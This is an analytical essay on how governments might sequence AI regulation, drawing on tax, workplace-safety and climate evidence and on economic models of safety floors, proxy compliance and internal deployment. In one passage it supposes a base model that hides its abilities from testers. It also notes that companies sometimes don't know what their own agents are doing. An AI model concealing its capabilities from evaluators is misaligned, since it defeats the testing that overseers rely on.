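In theory, self-reporting also saves an agency work. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* shows that an authority needn't look for violators who come forward, and that those violators exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. Suppose the fine is 10 and the chance of being caught is 30%, so a violator who stays silent expects to pay 3. If the authority charges slightly less than 3 for a self-reported violation, violators have a reason to come forward, and breaking the rule still costs them almost as much as before. But if the chance of being caught falls to zero, violators who stay silent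 pay nothing, so nobody will pay to confess. In this model, self-reporting therefore depends on inspections.

### What a press release added to an inspection

Publicizing violations is another way to increase an inspection's effect. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing a press release whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020).

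*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the $40,000 cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces with fines just above and just below it should be much alike, except that OSHA issued press releases only about those above. The data covered about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*, a Brazilian summary of the research. After a press release, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

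This is the most attractive estimate in the literature for an agency with few staff, but it is easy to misread. OSHA could issue publicity only after it had inspected a workplace, found serious violations and imposed a large fine, so publicity and inspections are complements almost by definition. But Johnson compared inspections with publicity to inspections without it, and both groups had inspections. The estimate also applies to fines near $40,000, and a press release about a much larger or smaller fine might have had a different effect.

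The result may also depend on who reads the news. Johnson finds signs that employers improved safety to avoid a costly reaction from their workers. The American Economic Association suggests that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, and that agencies might use social media to offset the loss.

### Climate policies alone and in combination

Every study discussed so far covers two or three instruments in a single country. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries from 1998 to 2022. Because they couldn't evaluate so many policies separately, they first used machine learning to find sudden, large falls in carbon dioxide emissions in one sector of a country, compared with other countries. Then they checked which policies that country had adopted or tightened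 around the same time.

The analysis found only 69 such falls in emissions, averaging 19.4%, and matched 63 to at least one policy. About 70% of the matched falls coincided with two or more policies. In Britain, for example, earlier research had credited a minimum carbon price for most of a fall in power station emissions. The new analysis shows that the carbon price was part of a broad package that included stricter air pollution standards, support for renewable energy and an announcement that coal plants would close.

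The 70% figure is weak evidence that the policies strengthened one another, because countries adopt climate policies often enough for two to fall close together by chance. If the 1,500 policies had been spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each country would have introduced or tightened one in each sector about every three years. A window of a few years around any date would often contain two. It would be more informative to know how often countries adopted several policies together without a sharp fall in emissions.

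OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025), which summarises the study, reports that policy mixes reduce emissions more than single policies do. This doesn't by itself show that the policies are complements. If one policy cuts emissions by 10%, another by 8%, and the two together by 15%, the mix cuts more than either policy alone, but the policies are substitutes. Complements would cut emissions by more than 18% together.

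The method could detect only falls in emissions of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the case, so a policy that works slowly would look like a failure. It also attributes each fall to whatever policies were introduced at about the same time, so a policy can get credit for a fall caused by another. Stechemesser and colleagues controlled for economic growth, population and weather, and they got similar results with other statistical methods. Those checks make it more likely that the falls were real, but they can't show which policies caused them.

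According to the OECD, the study found that carbon pricing has not consistently reduced emissions from electricity in developing countries, partly because prices were too low. This bears directly on weak capacity, because an instrument that works well in one country can do little in another if the government sets it too weakly.

### Applying the results to AI requirements

None of these studies tests an AI rule, but some pairs of AI requirements resemble the pairs in them more than others do.

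| Pair | Likely relationship | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | Complements while audits are rare, substitutes once they are common | Evidence from tax and pollution, with reasoning to extend it to AI |
| Evaluations and incident reports | Unclear | Reasoning only |
| Disclosure and enforcement | Complements | Evidence from workplace safety and tax |

The Chilean and Danish results on reporting and audits depended on records that someone other than the taxpayer had created. A developer's safety framework is more like income that only the taxpayer reports, the kind of income on which Danes evaded tax. The tax evidence therefore supports pairing audits with reporting in which outsiders supply some of the facts.

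Cloud companies could report how much computing power they sell to each developer, and an agency could compare the totals with the training runs that developers register. This would work less well than VAT receipts, because a firm that buys supplies gains from an accurate receipt, while a cloud company gains nothing from exposing a customer. The agency would also have no sales reports to check against when a developer uses its own data centres.

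Victims and users can also report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, because together they would produce the most evidence. They note that the US cybersecurity agency CISA already accepts both through one website. If the paper trail argument applies here too, users' reports would also lead developers to report more honestly, because a developer that expects a customer to report an incident has less to gain by keeping quiet about it.

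Ecuador shows how this pair could fail. If auditors check only whether a developer ran the tests it promised, the developer could run them all but cut effort elsewhere, for example by giving each test less computing power. Auditors should therefore be free to choose what to examine each time, which takes more skill than working through a fixed list. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors doesn't help with this question because it changed four things at once.

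No comparable evidence shows that evaluations and incident reports strengthen one another. Two requirements aren't complements just because they find different problems, though that is the usual argument for this pair, since evaluations reveal what a model can do before release and incident reports reveal what it does afterwards. Suppose a model has ten dangerous flaws, of which evaluations would find six and incident reports five. If the overlap is what chance would predict, three flaws would be found by both methods, and the two together would find eight. That is three fewer than the sum of what each would find alone, so they are substitutes. Methods with no overlap would be independent, with neither changing the value of the other.

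The two requirements become complements only if one makes the other work better. That is plausible, because an incident like the Hugging Face attack can suggest new tests, and evaluators can help an agency understand a report. But in the example, this learning would have to uncover more than three additional flaws before the pair was worth more than the two requirements' separate values added together, and a total of ten flaws leaves little room for that. An agency could still want both, since finding eight flaws is better than finding six, but it has no good reason to adopt them at the same time if it has staff for only one.

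The evidence is strongest that disclosure and enforcement strengthen each other. In Ecuador, most companies did nothing when they received information without a credible threat. In the second Chilean experiment, the threat of an audit made existing receipts more effective. OSHA's press releases multiplied the effect of inspections already carried out. The studies cover different countries, industries and types of information, but all suggest that publishing or collecting information achieves more when an agency can act on it.

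The OSHA result suggests a cheap step for an AI agency. If it finds that a developer has broken its own safety framework, it could publish the finding in plain language on the day it imposes the penalty. The developer's employees might be the most important readers, because skilled AI researchers can easily find another job and their employers know it. Similar pressure from workers seems to have driven the effect at OSHA, though nobody has tested this in AI. The figure of 210 inspections won't apply to AI, because OSHA's press releases reached many workplaces that might otherwise have heard nothing, while the few frontier developers already follow one another's troubles closely.

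### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chile's tax authority could experiment on more than 445,000 firms. An AI regulator overseeing five frontier developers couldn't put even two in each of four groups. It would also learn little from a simpler experiment. Suppose it imposed audits on two developers chosen at random and compared them with the other three. There are ten ways to choose two developers out of five, so the audited developers would be the two safest one time in ten even if the audits had no effect. The developers would also watch one another, and those without audits might improve their practices in case they were audited next.

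Severe harm from AI is so rare that detecting a change in its rate by counting cases would take too long. If the industry caused a catastrophe once every ten years on average, a regulator would have to see about 30 years without one before it could be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. The regulator would instead have to track more frequent events, such as near misses or broken promises, and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe.

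Even frequent incidents are hard to count without bias. A tax authority receives a return from every firm, whether or not it sends the firm a letter, but an AI regulator learns of many incidents only because companies have to report them. In an experiment, companies with no reporting duty would appear to have the fewest incidents, so the duty would look harmful even if it made AI much safer. The regulator would need to detect incidents equally well in every group, for example through reports from victims or a one-off inspection of every company at the end.

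The technology also changes during the experiment. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold over a two-year study. Comparing incidents before and after a new rule, as in Ecuador, would mostly measure that change. Comparing groups that start at the same time avoids this problem, but the results would still describe models no longer in use.

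Many more companies use AI than develop it, so a four-group test would be easier to run among companies that use it. New York City's law on hiring software would be a good place to try one. The city could take a list of about 400 employers, ask a random half to declare whether they use such software, and tell a separately chosen random half that it will inspect them within six months. This would create four groups of about a hundred. At the end, inspectors would visit a random sample from each group and check whether the employers had commissioned the bias audits that the law requires. The city already has authority over these employers, and most of the work would be sending letters and making perhaps a hundred visits.

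## How partial adoption can fail

A test with four groups, like the one New York City could run on employers, might show that employers with one requirement do worse than employers with none. This could happen because a requirement can do harm when it depends on another that is missing.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind, the theory of the second best. The best outcome requires several conditions to hold together. If one of them cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even if a government still can.

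Suppose a factory is a monopoly, so it keeps its price high by producing too little, and it pollutes for free, so it ignores the damage it does. Buyers would pay 100 for the first unit and 1 less for each further unit. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 50 in damage to the neighbours. Society's gain is what buyers would pay minus both costs.

| Reform | Output | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 400 |
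| Competition only | 80 | −800 |
| Pollution charge only | 15 | 337.5 |
| Both | 30 | 450 |

Introducing competition alone or a pollution charge alone makes society worse off. The monopolist's high price had been holding pollution down, so competition alone doubles both output and damage. The charge alone cuts output to 15, half the ideal level. A government that tried the reforms one at a time would reject both, even though together they make society better off.

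Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the proof without its usual economic setting. Someone chooses quantities x₁ to xₙ to maximise a value F, subject to a limit G = 0 on what is possible. At the best point,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i,

where Fᵢ is the value that a little more of xᵢ adds and Gᵢ is how much of the limit it uses up. Now suppose that something holds the left-hand ratio for x₁ at k times the right-hand one, with k different from 1. Solving the problem again with this extra constraint multiplies the right-hand side of the other conditions by factors that usually aren't 1. The targets for the other quantities therefore move, and the general theorem doesn't say in which direction.

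The theorem has limits that matter for AI rules. The other conditions still hold when F and G are separable, which roughly means that the quantity whose condition fails doesn't affect the trade-offs among the rest. Wiens adds that some kinds of constraint call for no surprising adjustments. If a duty to protect model weights from theft and a duty to summarise training data prevent unrelated harms, lacking one is no reason to drop the other.

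Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, reads the original result as showing that the effect of any single policy change depends on its context. He was disputing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that when a government can reach neither the ideal nor the true second best, the best policy in quite general circumstances is to meet the ideal conditions piecemeal. If Ng is right, an agency can adopt whatever rules it has the staff for, but if Lipsey is right, it has to look at the particular case first. Neither view supports waiting for a complete set of rules, since having no rules also falls short of the ideal.

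### A safety floor for specialists only

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, work through a case in which incomplete coverage makes AI products less safe. Their model has a general-purpose developer, the generalist, and a specialist that adapts the generalist's model for a field such as medicine. Events take place in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies.
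2. The companies agree on the share δ of the revenue that the generalist will receive.
3. The generalist brings the model to safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to β₁ or withdraws, in which case neither company earns anything.

In the simplest version customers pay only for safety, so revenue is r times β₁. The profits are

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² for the generalist, and

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)² for the specialist,

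where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The generalist invests 0.25 for the same reason. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

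The regulator now sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. Although the product already exceeds this floor, the generalist can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to raise safety from 0 to 0.49. The specialist would stay in business because its revenue of 0.245 would slightly exceed its cost of 0.2401. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. Without the floor, this strategy would have failed because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25, and the generalist would have earned only 0.125.

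That calculation holds the revenue shares fixed. Laufer and colleagues instead let the companies bargain over their shares after they learn of the floor. The generalist then receives about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before. The specialist makes no profit, and safety again ends up at 0.49.

A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but lower floors can cause larger losses. With equal shares, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by a quarter. Below 0.375, the floor has no effect because the generalist does better by investing as before.

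In general, a floor on the specialist backfires if it is lower than the safety level the companies would reach without it, and if the generalist earns more by leaving the specialist to comply minimally than by investing as usual. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor meets both conditions whenever each company receives part of the revenue. The range of such floors is wider when the generalist's share is larger.

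When the regulator covers both companies, with a floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without rules. A private agreement to make the same investments would not be credible, because the specialist moves last. Once the generalist had paid for its 0.5, the specialist would stop at 0.75, increasing its own profit and leaving the generalist with 0.125. The floors make the agreement credible because they prevent the specialist from stopping below 1.

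The floor's strength matters as well as its coverage. With equal shares, a floor of 1 on the specialist alone would also produce a safety level of 1. But the specialist would make no profit, while the generalist would earn about 0.41, so a specialist such as a start-up that adapts other companies' models might reasonably leave the market.

All of this concerns which companies a rule covers. The model doesn't include reports, evaluations or audits, so it provides no basis for adopting one before another. It does support covering the general-purpose developer early, as SB 53 and the EU's first duties for AI models do. New York City's law on hiring software is closer to the dangerous case because it makes employers responsible for the audit.

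Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 variants of a game in which customers pay for performance as well as safety, and floors just below the unregulated level backfired there too. In an example with one generalist and three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. These calculations involve imaginary companies that know each other's costs and always obey the law. They also assume that a specialist can make up any safety shortfall by spending enough. In practice, a medical software firm can filter out bad dosage advice, but it can't do much about a base model that hides its abilities from testers. A floor on specialists would be the wrong instrument for such risks, even if it were high.

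A regulator can avoid the harmful range by setting the minimum standard above what products already achieve. It needs to know what they achieve to do that, which is a modest argument for measuring performance or requiring disclosure before setting the standard.

### Compliance that stops at the visible part

Partial adoption can also achieve less than hoped without making anything worse. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a business customer. The seller chooses how easy its system is to check, t, and how much it does to reduce harm, e. The customer buys only if t reaches a required floor t̄, and then decides how much monitoring, m, to do. The probability of harm is θ − e, and the seller pays a penalty only if someone has evidence against it.

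The seller meets the floor for t and goes no further, because more openness would cost money and make violations easier to prove. Its effort to reduce harm is

e* = min{θ, (λF/kₑ) × [H(t̄, m*) + Δ]}.

Here λF is the scale of the penalties, kₑ is the cost of reducing harm, and Δ is the strength of independent audits. H is the pressure that comes from the required openness and the customer's monitoring:

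H(t̄, m*) = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm*)/(1 + βm*),

where α and β measure how much openness and monitoring help to produce evidence. The division by 1 + βm* is there because a seller that reduces harm also gives its customer less reason to monitor, which lowers the seller's expected penalties further.

Lock-in, the cost of changing supplier, reduces monitoring by the customer, because a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains less from catching the seller out. "Portability" means making it easier to change supplier. In the worked example, the probability of harm without effort is 0.6, the floor t̄ is 0.2, and all other parameters except lock-in and audits are 1. In this example, it would be best for society if the seller eliminated the harm entirely.

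| Setting | Lock-in | Audits (Δ) | Effort (e*) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Combined reform | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the top row, the seller satisfies every visible requirement but does less than half of what society would want. According to the appendix by Burnat and Davidson, audits with a strength of about 0.42 would eliminate the harm in this example at any level of lock-in. The combined reform uses audits more than twice as strong, so the bottom row doesn't show that audits and portability need each other.

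Incident reporting adds one more term:

e* = min{θ, (λF × [H(t̄, m*) + Δ] + μρ)/kₑ}.

Here ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on, and μ is the size of the penalties that follow. Audits and reports are separate terms in a sum, so each can work without the other. When lock-in is high, audits with a strength of 0.2 reduce expected harm by about 0.18, as do reports of the same strength, and using both reduces it by 0.36. They become substitutes once the seller has eliminated the harm, because adding the second instrument can't reduce it further.

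The model therefore can't support the claim that reporting fails without audits, but it would if ρ depended on the regulator's capacity. The model treats ρ as fixed, although Burnat and Davidson write that capacity helps determine it. Suppose a regulator can use only 5% of incidents without auditors, but 20% with auditors who can trace causes. Suppose also that the audits have a strength of 0.1, μ is 1, and lock-in is so high that customers don't monitor at all.

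| Requirements | Expected harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.42 | – |
| Reporting only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Audits only | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Together, the two requirements now prevent twice as much as the sum of their separate effects, so they are complements. The bonus of 0.15 is μ times the increase in ρ from the auditors. It would shrink if the agency could use most reports without the auditors, which an agency can check easily by counting how many of its last twenty reports led to a decision.

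Every instrument in the model increases the seller's effort, so adopting only some of them leaves harm too high but never raises it. The figures are illustrative, and the model covers one seller at one point in time. Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can turn into proxy compliance when auditor and client share an interest in looking rigorous. Such an audit adds almost nothing to Δ, even if it legally counts as an audit.

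### Activity the rules don't reach

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model gives the company a reason to use the model internally instead. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million by using a model internally and $12 million by releasing it, but release brings $3 million in compliance costs. Release would then net $9 million, so the developer does better by keeping the model internal, where it may run with fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's systems.

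*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how laws and bills in the EU and the United States treated companies' internal use of AI models as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come closest to covering it. Both require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. But neither defines "extensively," and a model can gradually go from an experiment to a daily tool without anyone deciding to deploy it.

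Internal models also change between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, giving it new tools and connecting it to other systems. If the company judges each change to be minor, it may have no duty to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary, even though by March the system can do far more than the one it assessed. The EU's Code of Practice suits this case better because it ties reassessment to changes in a model's abilities, but the company still decides which changes are material. The detailed report on a model is due when the company places it on the market, so for a model the company keeps internal, the AI Office mainly sees a general description of the company's safety process.

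The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, shows how a regulator can have strong powers but no way to start using them. The bill would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access, and officials can't send a request if they don't know which company to ask. New York's registration duty partly solves this by identifying developers, but it doesn't identify the models they run internally.

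These gaps in the law don't prove that any company has shifted to internal use to avoid it. Developers have strong reasons to use their best models internally regardless of the law. Kwon and Casper note that by late 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Developers also lose revenue by keeping a finished product off the market. A release rule is therefore more likely to affect prototypes and specialised models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, than a flagship product.

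The gap is also fairly easy to narrow, because developers already apply safety procedures to the models they sell, and extending them to comparable internal models needs no new regime. Kwon and Casper discuss applying duties according to what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This test follows the risk closely, but officials would depend on the company's own description. Officials could more easily verify a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power a company has used to run the model, but it would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. An agency with few staff should probably start with the mechanical threshold.

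### False reassurance

Kwon and Casper conclude that current rules look comprehensive but cover little of what happens inside companies. People who believe the rules are comprehensive may become less vigilant. For example, California's first annual summary of AI incidents could omit the Hugging Face attack, which fell below the reporting threshold, and a reader unaware of the omission might conclude that the year had gone well.

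This kind of mistake cannot happen in the proxy-compliance model, because the customer sees exactly how much the seller does to reduce harm. Suppose instead that the customer in the portability case trusts an official seal of approval and stops monitoring, that the seller expects this, and that the seal changes nothing else. The seller's effort falls from 0.33 to 0.18, and expected harm rises from 0.27 to 0.42, which is higher than in the original case with high lock-in.

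How much this matters depends on what people would otherwise have done. Most members of the public have few precautions to drop, because they can't test a frontier model or avoid its effects, but companies that buy AI systems, insurers and legislators do have some. A legislator who believes the state already collects incident reports has less reason to fund an inspector. On the other hand, SB 53's failure to cover the attack was informative, because officials had to explain the law's threshold at a public hearing within weeks, which they wouldn't have had to do if there were no law.

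The easiest remedy is to state the limits of every official statement, as the FRONTIER Act would require its licensed auditors to do. An incident summary could give the reporting threshold and list the publicly known events that fell below it. This would take one official a few days a year.

### Early rules as obstacles and as steps

A weak first rule may also prevent a stronger one. Companies that have built their procedures around it have a reason to defend it, legislators may consider the subject closed, and a weak national law can forbid states from going further. Climate policy has the longest record of such effects. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, discuss the danger of "bad lock-in", where an early policy gives some groups a reason to resist a better one. They worry most about subsidies, because recipients fight to keep them. *Policy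 sequencing toward decarbonization* finds that the sequence of policies in California and the EU worked politically but faces problems with lock-in and with companies capturing excess profits.

The same literature contains the best argument for starting with an imperfect rule. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) proposes that early policies can remove the barriers to stricter ones. A co-author's summary on Legal Planet, *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), lists four kinds of barrier: cost, the distribution of gains and losses, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without contributing. A government should therefore judge a first policy partly by which of these barriers it lowers.

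Weak institutions are the barrier most similar to limited regulatory capacity, and the 2017 paper describes how Germany and California overcame it. Germany's environment ministry, founded in 1986, was mainly responsible for nuclear safety and had little knowledge of energy policy. It took charge of a law supporting renewable electricity in 1991, used what its staff had learned to design a much larger law in 2000, and led the country's work on the EU's emissions trading system from 2003. California gave climate policy to its Air Resources Board, which already had expert technical staff and decades of experience regulating air pollution. The state also tried several measures as agency rules before the legislature wrote them into law.

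Early policies created allies as well. Renewable energy companies and some utilities were profiting from California's rules, and they helped defend the state's climate law against a 2010 ballot measure to undo it. Germany kept the support of its opponents by giving energy-intensive companies exemptions, which by 2016 covered more than 2,100 firms and about a quarter of the country's electricity use. This support is expensive, and others have to pay the exempted share.

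Looking only at climate leaders such as Germany and California makes sequencing seem more reliable than it is. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high?*, studied two EU policies through documents and interviews with 19 experts, and found that early choices helped to tighten later rules. But they deliberately picked policies where they expected to see tightening. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing. That makes it harder to dismiss the leaders as exceptions, although the order alone doesn't prove that the early policies caused the later ones. A country whose voters care about the climate might adopt the easy measure first and the hard one later,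 without the first having helped the second.

Pahle and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. Anyone who claims that one policy enabled another should identify the barrier, explain how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. California's AI law, SB 53, doesn't yet meet this test, because the push for a wider reporting duty came from the attack on Hugging Face and not, as far as anyone knows, from filings under the law. SB 53 did make the next step easier by providing a definition that legislators could amend and an office that could explain what the definition had missed.

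The argument about allies applies less well to AI than the argument about learning. Support for solar power created companies that would profit from more climate policy, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan creates no such industry. An audit requirement would, because auditors earn more when the law requires more audits. But auditors might also lobby for frequent, shallow audits and against state inspections, so they could end up obstructing stricter oversight.

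Germany also had nine years between its first renewable energy law and the larger one, but frontier AI changes too fast for a regulator to learn at that pace. A first AI rule should therefore include the means to replace it, such as a fixed review date, the data the agency will need for the review, and authority to adjust definitions without a new law. SB 53 came first but gives no agency that authority, so it is a poor example of this approach.

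### Signs a regulator can watch for

Different failures leave different traces, and most of these traces also have an innocent explanation that the agency has to rule out.

| What may be happening | What the regulator would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A weak floor is backfiring | Adapted products sit exactly at the floor, while base models become less safe or specialists' profits shrink | Competition among specialists has increased |
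| Companies are complying only visibly | Documents are complete, but independent tests give worse results than the companies' own | The two sets of tests used different conditions |
| Risk is moving inside companies | Internal use takes a growing share of computing power, and finished models wait longer for release | Models have become more useful for research |
| The rule is giving false reassurance | Customers cut their own checks, and independent measurements show no improvement | The checks were duplicating each other |
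| The first rule is blocking a stronger one | Companies cite it against every amendment, and its coverage and enforcement never grow | The amendments were poor |
| The first rule is enabling a stronger one | Later rules use data from earlier filings and correct faults that staff found in them | A scandal would have led to the same change |

For the last two rows, Leipprand and colleagues suggest tracking three things over time: how ambitious a policy's targets are, how much it covers, and whether its design makes the targets enforceable. The number of rules is a poor substitute, because a government could add a new reporting form every year without making progress on any of the three.

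Products that sit exactly at a floor are weak evidence on their own that the floor has backfired, since any effective floor will produce some. To judge whether it has backfired, the regulator needs to know how safe the products were before the rule took effect. It also needs to know what share of computing power companies used internally and what checks customers ran before then. The regulator can collect this information before its first rule applies by running one set of tests on the current base models, sending five developers a short questionnaire, and calling perhaps twenty of their customers.

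The figures also help the agency choose its next step, because the failures call for different remedies. If independent tests keep contradicting companies' reports, stronger audits are the obvious addition. If companies are shifting work to internal systems they don't release, more audits of released products would miss it, and the agency should widen its existing rule to cover those systems. If base models are getting worse under a minimum standard for specialized models, the agency should extend the standard to base models or raise it above what products achieved without it.

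## The orders governments have followed

The EU passed its AI rules in one law and phased them in. California dropped its most demanding requirements to get a law passed, and Illinois later revived one of them. Two U.S. representatives have so far failed to pass several requirements in a single bill.

### The EU timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since then its duties have arrived, or are due to arrive, in this order:

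| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over those providers, and rules on labelling AI content |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
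| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The European Commission explains the gradual start as a way to learn from the first rules before applying the rest. That is probably only part of the reason, since officials learn little about testing a frontier model from applying a ban on social scoring. The year between the model duties and the enforcement powers had a clearer purpose. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office would use it to help providers comply, particularly those that had signed the Code of Practice. The office was also still recruiting staff.

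The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which cover systems such as hiring software, because most of the technical standards were late. According to Christoph, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules until standards and assessment bodies were ready, with December 2027 as the latest start for most systems. The amendments that became law set fixed dates instead, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready, so the EU could face the same problem again in late 2027.

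Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules and the AI Office's enforcement powers would have started on the same day, but the delay separated them by 16 months. The office supervises some high-risk systems as well as models, so the delay also kept it from having to start both jobs at once. The EU now enforces its rules for frontier models well before its rules for hiring software, more because the standards were late than because of any judgement about which risks are worse.

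### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month by requesting information from AI companies, though accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that she published it that weekend.

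Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received letters with questions about safety, and about twenty received letters with questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that is probably the total for both groups, which is how Borak reports it.

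In the safety letters, the Commission asked companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. It also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. An official can check in minutes whether a summary exists, but judging the quality of an outside evaluation takes an expert. With this split, the Commission therefore reserved its scarcest expertise for the roughly ten companies that received safety letters.

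By early November the companies had replied and the office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said that the two companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

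The European duty has produced reports, while California's didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face. But the reports left out enough that officials had to write again three months after their powers began. Virkkunen mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step.

### A few companies or every kind of harm

The August letters largely match Chloé Touzet's advice to concentrate on the companies with the most capable models. She had told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because neither had yet produced a visible "warning shot".

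The Commission's spokesman said the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright. But Help Net Security notes that providers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The questionnaires' focus gives Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who had warned against neglecting fundamental rights, more reason to be disappointed.

A small office gains a lot by concentrating on catastrophic risks. It can ask ten companies the same questions and compare their answers, and a catastrophe caused by one of their models might be irreversible. But threats to rights already affect many people. If the office never asks about them, it won't learn how to judge the answers, and companies will notice that it isn't asking.

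The strength of Lazaro Cabrera's argument depends largely on whether other regulators or laws can cover the remaining harms. National authorities supervise most AI systems other than the models themselves. The Commission can also use other laws. In January 2026, for example, it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexual images produced by its Grok tool. But the high-risk rules, which would do most to protect people such as job applicants, don't start until December 2027. Until then, the argument is stronger than it would have been under the original timetable.

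### California's two bills

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September and signed SB 53 a year later.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of mass casualties or similar harm was unreasonable | Not forbidden, but large developers must follow their own plans |
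| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, with no injury needed | Usually within 15 days, and most categories require injury or large-scale damage |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 would also have created a state board to help update the definition of a covered model and set rules for auditors. SB 53 has no such board, which is one reason only the legislature can now correct its definitions.

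Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened the expert group whose work became the basis for SB 53.

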